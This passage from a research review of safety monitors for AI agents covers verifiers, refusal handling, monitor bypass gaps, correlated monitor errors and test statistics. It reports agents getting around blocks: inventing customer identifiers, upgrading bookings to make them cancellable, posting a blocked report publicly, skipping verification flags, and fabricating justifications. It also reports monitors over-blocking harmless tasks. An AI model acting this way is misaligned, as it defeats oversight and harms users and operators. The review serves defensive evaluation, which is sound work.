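In a conversation, Soteria writes a new plan at each turn. On the airline tasks, this raised the average cost per task from 3.1 to 12.5 cents for GPT-5.4-mini and from 32 to 80 cents for Opus. Planning added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each turn, depending on the model. For three of the four models, it added at least 7 seconds in the slowest 1% of turns.

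Toolathlon tasks start from a single request, so one plan is enough for each. On these tasks, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models. With Opus, it cost 43 cents per task instead of 97. A plan cuts out wasted steps, but some of the saving may come from giving up sooner, since the unguarded Opus agent finished more tasks.

The monitor's checks took almost no time. Runs with the monitor were faster overall, with a median of about 1 second per step compared with 2.5 seconds without it, which He and colleagues attribute to the agent not having to recover from its own bad calls.

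### What 100% conformance means

Conformance here means obeying the 98 rules that He and colleagues wrote for the three benchmarks. Translating a policy into rules is error-prone, as the section on written rules showed, and the researchers corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. That is good practice for a deployed system, but the tests therefore don't show how well a first set of rules would work on new tasks.

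Some of the published airline rules are looser than the policy:

- Compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The rule accepts either amount in both cases, so an agent could pay double for a delay and count as fully conformant.
- The cancellation rule accepts any insured reservation. The paper's own example plan accepts insurance only if the customer cancels because of health or weather.
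- The policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change. None of the 24 airline rules covers this, since the history they apply to contains only tool calls.

In a more awkward baseline failure, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have blocked the agent for skipping the flown-status check. But as far as I can tell, no rule on the list forbids the upgrade itself, so an agent that upgraded, looked up the reservation again, confirmed that no flight had been flown and then cancelled would pass.

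Sometimes the policy doesn't determine whether an action is allowed. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven airline tasks affected by ambiguous or conflicting clauses. A later release of the benchmark revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. In that release, two tasks depend on the same clause, but task-specific instructions allow a workaround in one and rule it out in the other, so no single formula for the clause could give both answers.

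The proofs also assume that the tools behave as their contracts specify. If the flown-status tool reports "none flown" because its data are a day old, the verified plan cancels the reservation and the monitor allows it. A postcondition test can catch a result that contradicts the contract, such as a cancelled reservation whose status is still "active", but not a wrong result that is plausible.

### CaMeLoT, loops and long plans

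*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection in which one model writes the plan as restricted Python code and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. CaMeLoT turns the code into a finite-state model and gives it to a model checker, a program that explores every path. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback.

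The researchers wrote seven rules and an unsafe plan for each. One rule, for an agent on a computer security team, is that every incident ticket it opens must eventually be resolved or passed to the response team. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL, which checks each call as it happens, caught one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to enforce, so the test shows what CaMeLoT can express, not how often it would help.

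CaMeLoT could check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for the AgentDojo benchmark in advance, from the plan alone. Others depend on facts such as who has access to a shared file when the agent uses it, so CaMeL still checks them during execution. In 97 ordinary tasks with no planted attacks, both systems blocked 17 of the plans. That is a lot of refusals for harmless requests, though the researchers had switched off plan repair for this test.

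The two verifiers also treat loops differently. Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state, which rules out retrying a tool until it responds. CaMeLoT accepts loops but models each one as if it could run any number of times, including numbers that could never happen, so it may reject a safe plan. CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions on branches, so unlike Soteria, it couldn't confirm that a plan cancels only bookings under 24 hours old.

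Plan length is a harder limit. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may take hundreds. Checking is much easier when developers lay out the workflow in advance, and Dantas and colleagues cite one tool that checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But most agents plan as they go, so they have no such graph to check.

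### VerifyLLM: asking a language model to review the plan

Where nobody has written contracts or rules, a language model can check the plan against common sense. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) does this for household robots. It goes through the plan one action at a time, with a few neighbouring actions as context, and asks a model whether to keep, move or remove the action, or insert another before it. If a plan for making tea pours twice and never adds tea, the system should remove the second pouring and insert a step that adds a tea bag.

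The researchers compared the revised plans with reference plans from a household simulator. Similarity is the length of the longest sequence of actions that the two plans share, divided by the length of the longer plan. The other columns are averages per plan.

| Plans | Similarity | Missing actions | Extra actions | Ordering errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 0.07 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 16.5 |
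| Reviewed by Llama 3.2 1B | 0.10 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Reviewed by Claude | 0.18 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Reviewed by Claude, no temporal logic | 0.18 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 9.8 |

Even the best version omitted about ten actions per plan, almost exactly as many as before. The main improvement is in ordering errors, but that measure compares the plans position by position, so one missing step near the start makes everything after it count as an error. A task such as making tea can also be done well in many ways, so a plan can be safe without resembling the reference.

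Grigorev and colleagues report that their method, VerifyLLM, beat three simpler kinds of review. But VerifyLLM's best figures come from runs with Claude, while the simpler reviews all used the small Llama model. When both use Llama, VerifyLLM's advantage is small, and its plans had more missing actions than the others.

Before the review, the system translates the task into temporal logic, a formal language for order and time. The last row of the table shows that this contributed very little, and the paper's example suggests a reason. Its formula for tea requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve at some point, but doesn't specify the order. The model gets these statements only as hints, and no program checks the final plan against them. The plan is therefore checked by a reviewer model, with no stronger guarantee than the reviewers for single actions provide.

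### SafeInferCom: checking while the model is still reasoning

Reasoning models write long deliberations before they answer, and they can abandon a good plan along the way. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeInferCom* that a 32-billion-parameter model failed 32 of 100 tasks that required planning a lift's trips. In 27 of those failures, the model had produced a valid plan during its reasoning but then abandoned it.

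Their system pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. It asks the same model to write down the plan implied by its reasoning so far, and a conventional program checks that plan against a formal model of the task. There are four responses:

- If the plan is valid, generation stops and that plan is the answer.
- If it is safe so far but incomplete, the model carries on.
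- If a step is unsafe, the model receives a description of the error and continues from there.
- If the same error appears at three checks in a row, the model is told to rethink its whole approach.

"Unsafe" mostly means impossible here, such as picking up a block that has another on top of it.

The written plan matched human readings of the reasoning in 87.5% of 128 cases. A mismatch can waste effort, but it can't lead to an invalid plan being accepted, because the system returns the same plan that the program checked.

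Xu and colleagues compared this with the simpler method of checking the finished plan and requesting a new one if it fails, for up to three rounds. The figures are the share of 500 planning tasks each method solved.

| Method | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Check finished plans and retry | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
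| Both | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

Checking during generation is therefore not clearly better than checking at the end, and it did worse for the 14B model. Combining the two worked best for every model and used fewer tokens than retrying alone. For the 32B model, the combination also took less time on average than a single unchecked attempt (116 seconds versus 132), because the model could stop as soon as it had a valid plan.

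In a household simulator, SafeInferCom raised the 14B model's success rate from 20% to 59%, but used 3.6 times as many tokens. Adding retries raised the success rate to 69%.

As with Soteria, a plan is valid only under the task model someone supplied. If that model is accurate and complete, a language model may not be needed to write the plan. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 500 planning tasks. Xu and colleagues consider their method useful where a program can check a sequence of actions but no ready-made planner exists, as in the household simulator.

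## What the agent does after a block

When a monitor refuses a call, the agent's best next step depends on the reason. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have fixed the call. The paper's monitor checks every call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The refused calls came from five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, working on τ²-Bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks.

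| What would have fixed the call | Refusals |
|---|---|
| One of the agent's own tools (the agent had mostly tried to operate the customer's phone) | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing: the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing: the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In about a fifth of these cases, the agent should have dropped the action. In the others, it could legitimately continue, but seldom by repeating the same call.

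### Stop, ask, retry or substitute

Stopping takes the least effort and is the right response for the cases in the last two rows. In the other cases, stopping abandons a task that the policy would have let the agent finish, and it can leave work half done.

Asking a person takes time and attention, and works only if someone is there to answer. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but gave them no way to get approval for a change. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. These figures exclude the medical tasks, where the monitor also refused to register patients. Blocks can also make agents turn to a person too readily. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conversations that open with an ordinary request and then turn into an attempt at manipulation. With a reviewer model called Policy-Guard in place, Claude Opus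 4.8 passed the customer to a human before finishing the ordinary request in 19 of about 350 conversations, compared with 1 without it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the number rose from 2 to 29.

A retry uses more tokens and, as with resampling, gives the check another chance to miss something. The agent may also choose a less safe way to do the task. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file before uploading it and finds the scanner unavailable. It could use another scanner or upload the file unscanned, and either would complete the task. Anthropic reports a real case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. In another incident, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent reran the deployment with a flag that skips verification. Any retry or new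 approach therefore has to pass the same check as the first attempt.

The last option is to replace the blocked action with a prepared alternative. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small edit to the refused call and proves that the rules allow the result. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these edits sent a refund to the original payment method. Another 18 charged a flight change to the customer's card instead of a travel certificate, which satisfies the rule but would still need the customer's agreement. The researchers ran the search only on recorded refusals, so nobody knows yet how agents or customers would respond.

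### The Verifier Tax

The best-known evidence that agents recover badly after a block comes from Sah and colleagues, who used 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task three times with every combination of two small open-weight models and three architectures, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the baseline, the model's tool calls ran unchecked. Triad added a planner and a verifier, and Triad-Safety also gave the verifier the policy's safety rules. The same model played every role, so the verifier was a copy of the agent it checked. After a rejection, the agent received the verifier's criticism and tried again, but after three rejections in one turn the system ran the last proposal anyway.

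The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the proposals that broke a rule, but the safe success rate never exceeded 5.3%. The table compares the baseline with Triad-Safety.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
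| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a monitor, and overall success hardly changed with one, so the table doesn't show that blocking ruined the agents' work. But the monitor didn't turn unsafe successes into safe ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, it didn't turn them into failures either, and nearly all of the model's successes still broke a rule.

That is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate. Sah and colleagues cite the rule that accepts the last proposal after three rejections, but only 28 runs reached three rejections. More likely, the verifier and the later audit applied different standards. The audit counted any made-up identifier as a violation, and it found one in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one of them, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked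 up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. That was a baseline run, but the verifier might well have approved the call, because its instructions said to approve any tool that searches for a customer.

Recovery rates after a rejection were low, but these models failed most tasks even without one. Across the two architectures with a verifier, 21.3% of runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error (such as a badly formed call) succeeded, counting unsafe successes. Runs with only rejections did slightly worse, at 18.7%. The rate was 13.1% for runs with only tool errors and 7.7% for runs with both. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections and more tool errors, so these differences don't measure the effect of a rejection.

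More than 95% of the verifier's rejections were followed by a proposal that passed. In the 28 runs that had three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time, and only one of those runs succeeded. Sah and colleagues conclude that a higher retry limit would have made almost no difference.

The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation. Token use rose by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. For example, GPT-OSS-20B went from about 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per run on airline tasks. Most of the increase probably came from routine planning and checking, since each turn needs at least three model calls even if the verifier rejects nothing.

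Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the result and gave it their lowest certainty rating. The baseline agents, which had no verifier, also invented identifiers, so the data don't fully support their claim that agents do this to get around blocked paths. They also suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that refusals are rare in training data, so a block puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation where its errors compound.

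### Checking where an identifier came from

Sah and colleagues propose a remedy, the Strict Grounding Gate, which rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. They haven't tested it. A gate that accepted only identifiers returned by tools would be too strict, because it would block the airline agent's first lookup, which uses RES123, an identifier supplied by the customer.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure. For each argument of a call, a program works through these steps until one applies:

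1. If the value exactly matches something the user supplied or a trusted constant, record that as its source.
2. If it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result, give it the same source as that field.
3. If it is clearly a transformation of known values, combine their sources.
4. If its origin is unclear and the argument confers authority, treat it as untrusted.
5. Otherwise ask a language model, and choose the cautious label if the model is unsure.

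The reviewer in auto mode can't trace job abc123 to a query. An ordinary program could do this by searching the tool results for "abc123" and giving the reviewer only the answer, without exposing it to any instructions planted in the text.

Exact matching will also reject some correct values. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) points out that a correct argument isn't always a copy of visible text. For instance, if an agent adds up the prices of two returned items, the total may not appear anywhere in the session.

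An agent can use a genuine identifier that points to the wrong record. Of the calls that Sankar and colleagues' monitor stopped, 268 involved an order or other record that didn't belong to the customer. Catching these calls requires checking the database for who owns the record, as well as checking where the identifier came from.

### Results with stronger agents

Later results are more encouraging. Agent-C and Soteria, described earlier, both raised safe completion while blocking every violation of their rules. Sankar and colleagues found a small loss in task completion. Their agents completed 72.7% of the τ²-Bench tasks without a monitor, 68.9% when the refusal message included only the fact that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also included the broken rule and a hint. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

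With hints, success rose by about 2.5 points in both the airline and telecom domains, but in retail it fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. For a shop considering such a monitor, the retail figure is more relevant than the average.

Even without the monitor, these agents broke far fewer rules than those in Sah and colleagues' study. They made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 runs, so the monitor had few unsafe successes to turn into safe ones. The two studies also define violations differently, so this isn't a failed replication. It does suggest that near-zero safe success isn't typical of agents that can do the job.

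Even here, agents rarely recovered. Sankar and colleagues count a refused action as recovered if the agent later met the missing requirement and carried out the action. That happened for 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5%) after a bare refusal and 48 of 526 (9.1%) with hints. But many refused actions could not be recovered in this sense, because they were forbidden, already done or up to the customer to perform. Agents solved about three-quarters of the tasks in which they recovered, compared with about 35% of those in which they met a refusal and never recovered.

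An agent's ability to recover also depends on whether the block was justified. In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' tests, Policy-Guard blocked at least one call in 40.6% of GPT-OSS-120B's legitimate tasks, but the agent completed 84.1% of all its legitimate tasks, so at least 60% of the blocked ones must have succeeded. This model sometimes broke policy even on legitimate requests, so some of the blocks probably corrected real mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 made no such breaches, so blocking it had none to correct. Policy-Guard blocked a call in only 15.5% of its legitimate tasks, but its success rate fell from 94.5% to 85.0%, which suggests that it failed more than half of the tasks in which it was blocked.

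### What a refusal message should contain

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *MENTOR* that an agent can keep trying blocked calls if it isn't given a compliant next step. When their monitor refuses a call, it names another call the agent must make first or supplies corrected arguments. For example, if an agent tries to book a trip before checking the distance, the refusal directs it to the distance check. With these hints, agents repeated the refused call unchanged after 22% of refusals, compared with 30% without them. The monitor also refuses to let the agent finish while a required step is outstanding. This helps enforce rules that something must eventually happen, which blocking alone can't do, although the agent can still run out of turns before taking the step.

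For the airline agent, a useful refusal might read: "The cancellation of RES123 did not run. Policy requires a flown-status check on RES123 first. Run that check, then propose the cancellation again if no flight has been flown." If the booking is 26 hours old, the message should say that no further step will make it eligible for cancellation and that the agent should tell the customer. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) likewise classifies a permission denial as an error that the agent can't fix, so the correct response is to stop calling the tool and inform the user. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) includes this distinction in the guard model's verdict. The model returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse", and only "update" calls for another attempt.

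If the monitor tells a blocked agent which condition is missing, the agent may claim without evidence that the condition is met. In Anand and colleagues' example travel policy, business class requires an urgent reason, and agents often made one up. The monitor should therefore take such facts from a source the agent can't write to. In Sankar and colleagues' system, the customer's approval counts only if it comes through a separate confirmation step and matches the exact action and arguments. In their tests, a language model simulated this step and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly.

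Giving an agent more advice doesn't always help. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compared guided with neutral feedback after tool faults such as rate limits. In 104 paired runs with GPT-4o mini in which both kinds of feedback reached the agent, the agent did better with guided feedback in one pair and worse in 15. In those 15 guided runs, the agent still had six tools available but called none. The study tested faults, not policy refusals, but the result is a good reason to test a refusal's wording on the agent that will receive it.

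### Retry limits in coding agents

Coding agents seem to recover more often than customer-service agents. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of Auto-review's denials inside OpenAI. The earlier snapshot (four of seven) is too small to add much, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 90%. One possible reason for the difference is that programming often offers several ways to reach the same result, whereas an airline policy may allow only one. OpenAI's measure is also easier to meet than safe success, because it doesn't require the agent to complete the whole task correctly.

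Claude Code receives a denial as a tool result that contains the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block. Anthropic argues that this makes false alarms tolerable, because each one usually leads to a single retry and doesn't end the session. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and hands control to a person, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface. Auto-review also halts the agent after repeated denials, partly to discourage attempts to game the reviewer.

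The limit on denials determines how many times an agent can try an unsafe action. Suppose an agent keeps proposing versions of one such action, and the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The probability that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43% with a limit of three denials, and about 98% with a limit of 20. Real reviewers tend to repeat their verdicts on similar proposals, so the true risk is probably lower, but it still grows with the limit.

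The limit of three rarely interrupts ordinary work. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three safe actions. Three denials in a row therefore nearly always mean that the agent is persisting with something unsafe or that the reviewer keeps misjudging the same legitimate action. A person should review the session in either case. The session limit is easier to reach by accident, since 20 false alarms would accumulate over about 5,000 safe actions.

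Retry limits also prevent wasted computation. After a denial, *AgentSys* (2026) uses a language model to remove anything that looks like an instruction from the latest tool result, since it may have been planted there, and then runs the step again. Each attempt uses up part of a fixed budget, so a hostile web page can't keep the agent in this loop forever. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also gives its agents a fixed number of retries from the same screen.

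When Claude Code reaches its denial limit in an interactive session, it now falls back to manual approval, which did far worse than auto mode in Anthropic's study. A user who has just been told about three denials may read the next prompt more carefully than the study's paid testers did, but the study didn't test this.

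## Unsafe actions that the checks do not catch

Some unsafe actions get past a check even when it works as its developers intended. Earlier sections covered wrongly written rules, reviewers that misjudge the user's consent, and selectors that favour wrongly accepted candidates. This section covers causes outside the check's own logic, starting with actions that never reach the check.

### Actions that never reach the check

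A monitor can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where the developer installed it. For example, a gateway between an agent and its tools receives only the calls sent through it, and the agent's software may have other ways of affecting the computer. Actions that bypass the gateway don't appear in its log, so the log won't reveal the gap.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares a control's log with a second record from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles nearly all file, network and process operations. The program has an agent's software carry out the same 15 scripted actions in each deployment. An action counts as checked if the control evaluated it, as bypassed if it took effect without being evaluated, and as prevented if something other than the policy, such as a network filter, stopped it.

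If a control hadn't finished starting up, actions would appear to have bypassed it. Before each run, the program therefore proposes an action that the policy forbids, and it starts the run only after the control has refused the action and logged the refusal. It also searches the kernel's record for traces of every refused action, in case any took effect anyway. Operators could use both tests on a live system.

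Two of the deployments had nearly opposite gaps:

| Control | Tool calls checked (of 7) | Other actions checked (of 8) | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software's own permission checks plus a gateway | 7 | 0 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | 0 | 7 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

The two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions between them, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together. Adding the gateway to the permission checks provided more information about the tool calls but didn't extend the checks to any of the other eight actions.

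In theory, a control in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 kinds of action that the researchers identified, compared with one for a simple gateway. ActPlane covered fewer than 13 because it watches only some kernel operations. However, a gateway can read the text of an email before it goes out, whereas a kernel control has only low-level facts such as a file's location. The kernel control could therefore protect a folder but couldn't judge whether an email contains confidential information. It also can't determine by itself which tool call caused an operation, and its records include programs unrelated to the agent.

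These results cover only four of the 15 kinds of action, and the rest of the analysis is untested. An action counts as "checked" if it reached the control, even if the control wrongly allowed it. The most direct defence is to remove every unchecked way for the agent to cause the effect, by keeping credentials out of its reach or by having a sandbox block whatever the monitor doesn't handle. In one deployment, a network filter stopped two actions that the gateway never received.

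### Two checks that make the same mistake

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of unsafe actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If they always miss the same actions, the second monitor catches nothing that the first missed, and the rate stays at 10%. For a miss rate p and a correlation ρ between the monitors' errors, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation between errors | Unsafe actions that both miss |
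|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often language models err together when they judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Comparing written responses is a different task from approving actions, so these values are only a rough guide to how correlated monitors' errors would be.

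Choosing a second monitor from another company may not help much. Across the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

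Strong and weak models shared few errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the weak models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so letting one veto actions would probably block many safe ones.

An agent and its monitor can make the same mistakes. A well-intentioned agent proposes unsafe actions mostly because it mistakes them for safe ones. A monitor with similar judgement and the same information will probably find these actions unusually hard to identify as unsafe, so it may miss a much larger share of them than of a general collection of dangerous actions.

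Giving monitors different evidence addresses shared failures more directly than giving them different models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) considers an agent that pays invoices. If three monitors all read the same forged invoice, it can mislead all three, and the other two then add no protection beyond the first. In the paper's experiment, four small models each checked payments against three sources: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's website. Attacks that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved misled only the monitors that read the affected source.

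Zanolini then compared two kinds of rule for combining the twelve verdicts. A rule that required approval from readers of at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer. One attack aimed at stopping correct payments still succeeded against the two-source rule, because it left only the readers of a single source approving. Accepting their approval alone would have been unsafe, since a forgery in that source could produce the same approvals for a fraudulent payment. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the supplier record solved the problem for the attacks tested.

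Ferrando gives a smaller example of two monitors that complement each other. One tracked whether approvals and backups were recent enough, and the other read outgoing reports. Each alone let through two of six unsafe requests, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. The requests were designed to need both monitors, so the example doesn't show how often combining monitors would help.

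### When the monitor gives no answer

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. A layer that allows the action when this happens is called fail-open, and one that blocks it is called fail-closed. If the action has already run, a late decision to block it can at most prompt someone to repair the damage.

Suppose a monitor has auto mode's March error rates (17% misses and 0.4% false alarms) and gives no answer for a random 1% of actions.

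| Default | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| Block | 16.8% | 1.4% |

Blocking by default more than triples the false alarms for a modest reduction in misses, but it prevents long runs of unchecked actions, which can happen because failures tend to come in bunches. During an hour-long outage, a fail-open layer misses every unsafe action, and the agent may carry out hundreds of unchecked actions before anyone notices. A fail-closed layer makes the outage obvious because work stops, though stopping can also do harm, as with the half-finished website update described earlier.

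A single default therefore doesn't suit every action. During an outage, an airline agent could reasonably keep looking up reservations but not cancel them, and a vehicle would switch to its fallback.

Zanolini recommends a deadline after which the gateway refuses a payment that hasn't received enough approvals. The deadline has to be longer than the monitors' slowest normal response time, or the gateway will refuse good payments. Such a refusal isn't evidence that the payment is bad, so the agent should be told that no decision was made. Otherwise, it might tell the customer that policy forbids the request.

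An outage can also leave gaps in the history that a rule-based monitor relies on. If the monitor missed a completed refund, it might allow a second one. Ferrando's software marks a monitor as out of sync when an event fails to reach it, so the layer doesn't silently rely on an outdated record.

### Actions that obey the rules and still cause harm

An action can still do harm even when a monitor applies the right rule correctly and on time. The payment monitors, for example, check whether a payment matches the request and the company's records. If a dishonest employee made the request, a matching payment still passes.

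A robot's mistake may not cause harm until much later. Kim and colleagues, who survey robots that handle objects over many steps, describe how an error in recognizing an object or understanding an instruction can stay hidden until the robot touches something. Suppose a robot mistakes a full glass of water for an empty one and plans to put it away on its side. The plan follows every rule for empty glasses, and each movement stays within the limits on speed and force, but the water spills because the checks relied on the robot's mistaken classification of the glass as empty.

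For this reason, the survey warns that making one layer safer doesn't make the whole robot safe. It also separates three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse:

- **Formal guarantees** cover every case within a model, such as every path through a plan.
- **Statistical evidence** supports a claim about how often something happens, such as a miss rate with a confidence interval, for cases like those sampled.
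- **Empirical evidence** shows that a method worked in particular trials, such as fewer spills in one simulator, without a guarantee for other conditions.

Kim and colleagues don't count higher task success or general robustness as evidence of safety unless a study connects it to a particular hazard. They found little formal support for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, where a robot can easily break something or hurt someone.

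### How many test cases a low miss rate requires

A test with no misses doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent dangerous cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. For small m, (1 − m)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵐⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n

| Dangerous cases, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
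|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For 20 cases, the table gives the exact figure because the approximation is slightly too high.) Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses, or about 475 with one miss.

Even a good monitor will often fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. A developer who expects a miss rate only slightly below the target needs many more cases.

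In Zanolini's experiment, none of the small monitors approved any of 20 plain frauds, but with so few tests, each monitor could still miss up to 14% of such frauds. Attacks tailored to Claude Opus 5.5 changed none of 640 verdicts, so attacks of this kind probably succeed at most about 0.5% of the time. A new kind of attack could succeed far more often.

Repeating a test case adds less information than testing a new one. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on Claude, for example, covered 72 scenarios. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 attacks were independent, but about 4% if repeats of a scenario always came out the same way, because the test would then amount to 72 cases.

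Collecting enough dangerous cases from ordinary use is slow. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, it takes about 300,000 actions to produce 300 dangerous ones, and someone has to identify them without relying on the monitor. Developers therefore construct many of their test cases, which may be easier to recognize than real ones.

These calculations also assume that the agent behaves in use as it did in the test. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee recent models are weakening, some faster than expected.

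### OSGuard: scoring safety and completion together

*OSGuard* measures both a monitor's errors on single actions and its effect on whole tasks. Each of its 45 desktop tasks has harmless instructions and a safe solution, but the computer also contains something the agent must leave alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser holds history from other sites that the agent should keep. A program inspects the final state to determine whether the agent finished the task and whether it damaged anything else. The tasks were altered from versions that the agent could complete, so its failures on them are mainly failures of safety.

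| Outcome of 45 tasks | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Stopped after repeated blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28 | 17 | |
| Agent with guardrail | 28 | 15 | 2 |

Of the 17 unsafe completions, the guardrail turned one into a safe run and stopped another. It also stopped a run that had succeeded safely without it, and counting only unsafe completions would leave out that lost success. With so few changes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

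The guardrail used Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In a separate test of 324 single actions, this was the best of four systems, correctly classifying 79.9% as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Its published scores imply that it missed about 30% of the unsafe ones. All four systems did much worse on actions from the altered tasks than on ordinary ones. The paper suggests that the hazards that mislead the agent are also hard for the guardrail to recognize, which would explain why most of the unsafe runs stayed unsafe.

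Another of the four, DeAction, scored 84% on its developers' own benchmark. With the same underlying model, it scored 58% on *OSGuard* and caught only 21% of the unsafe actions.
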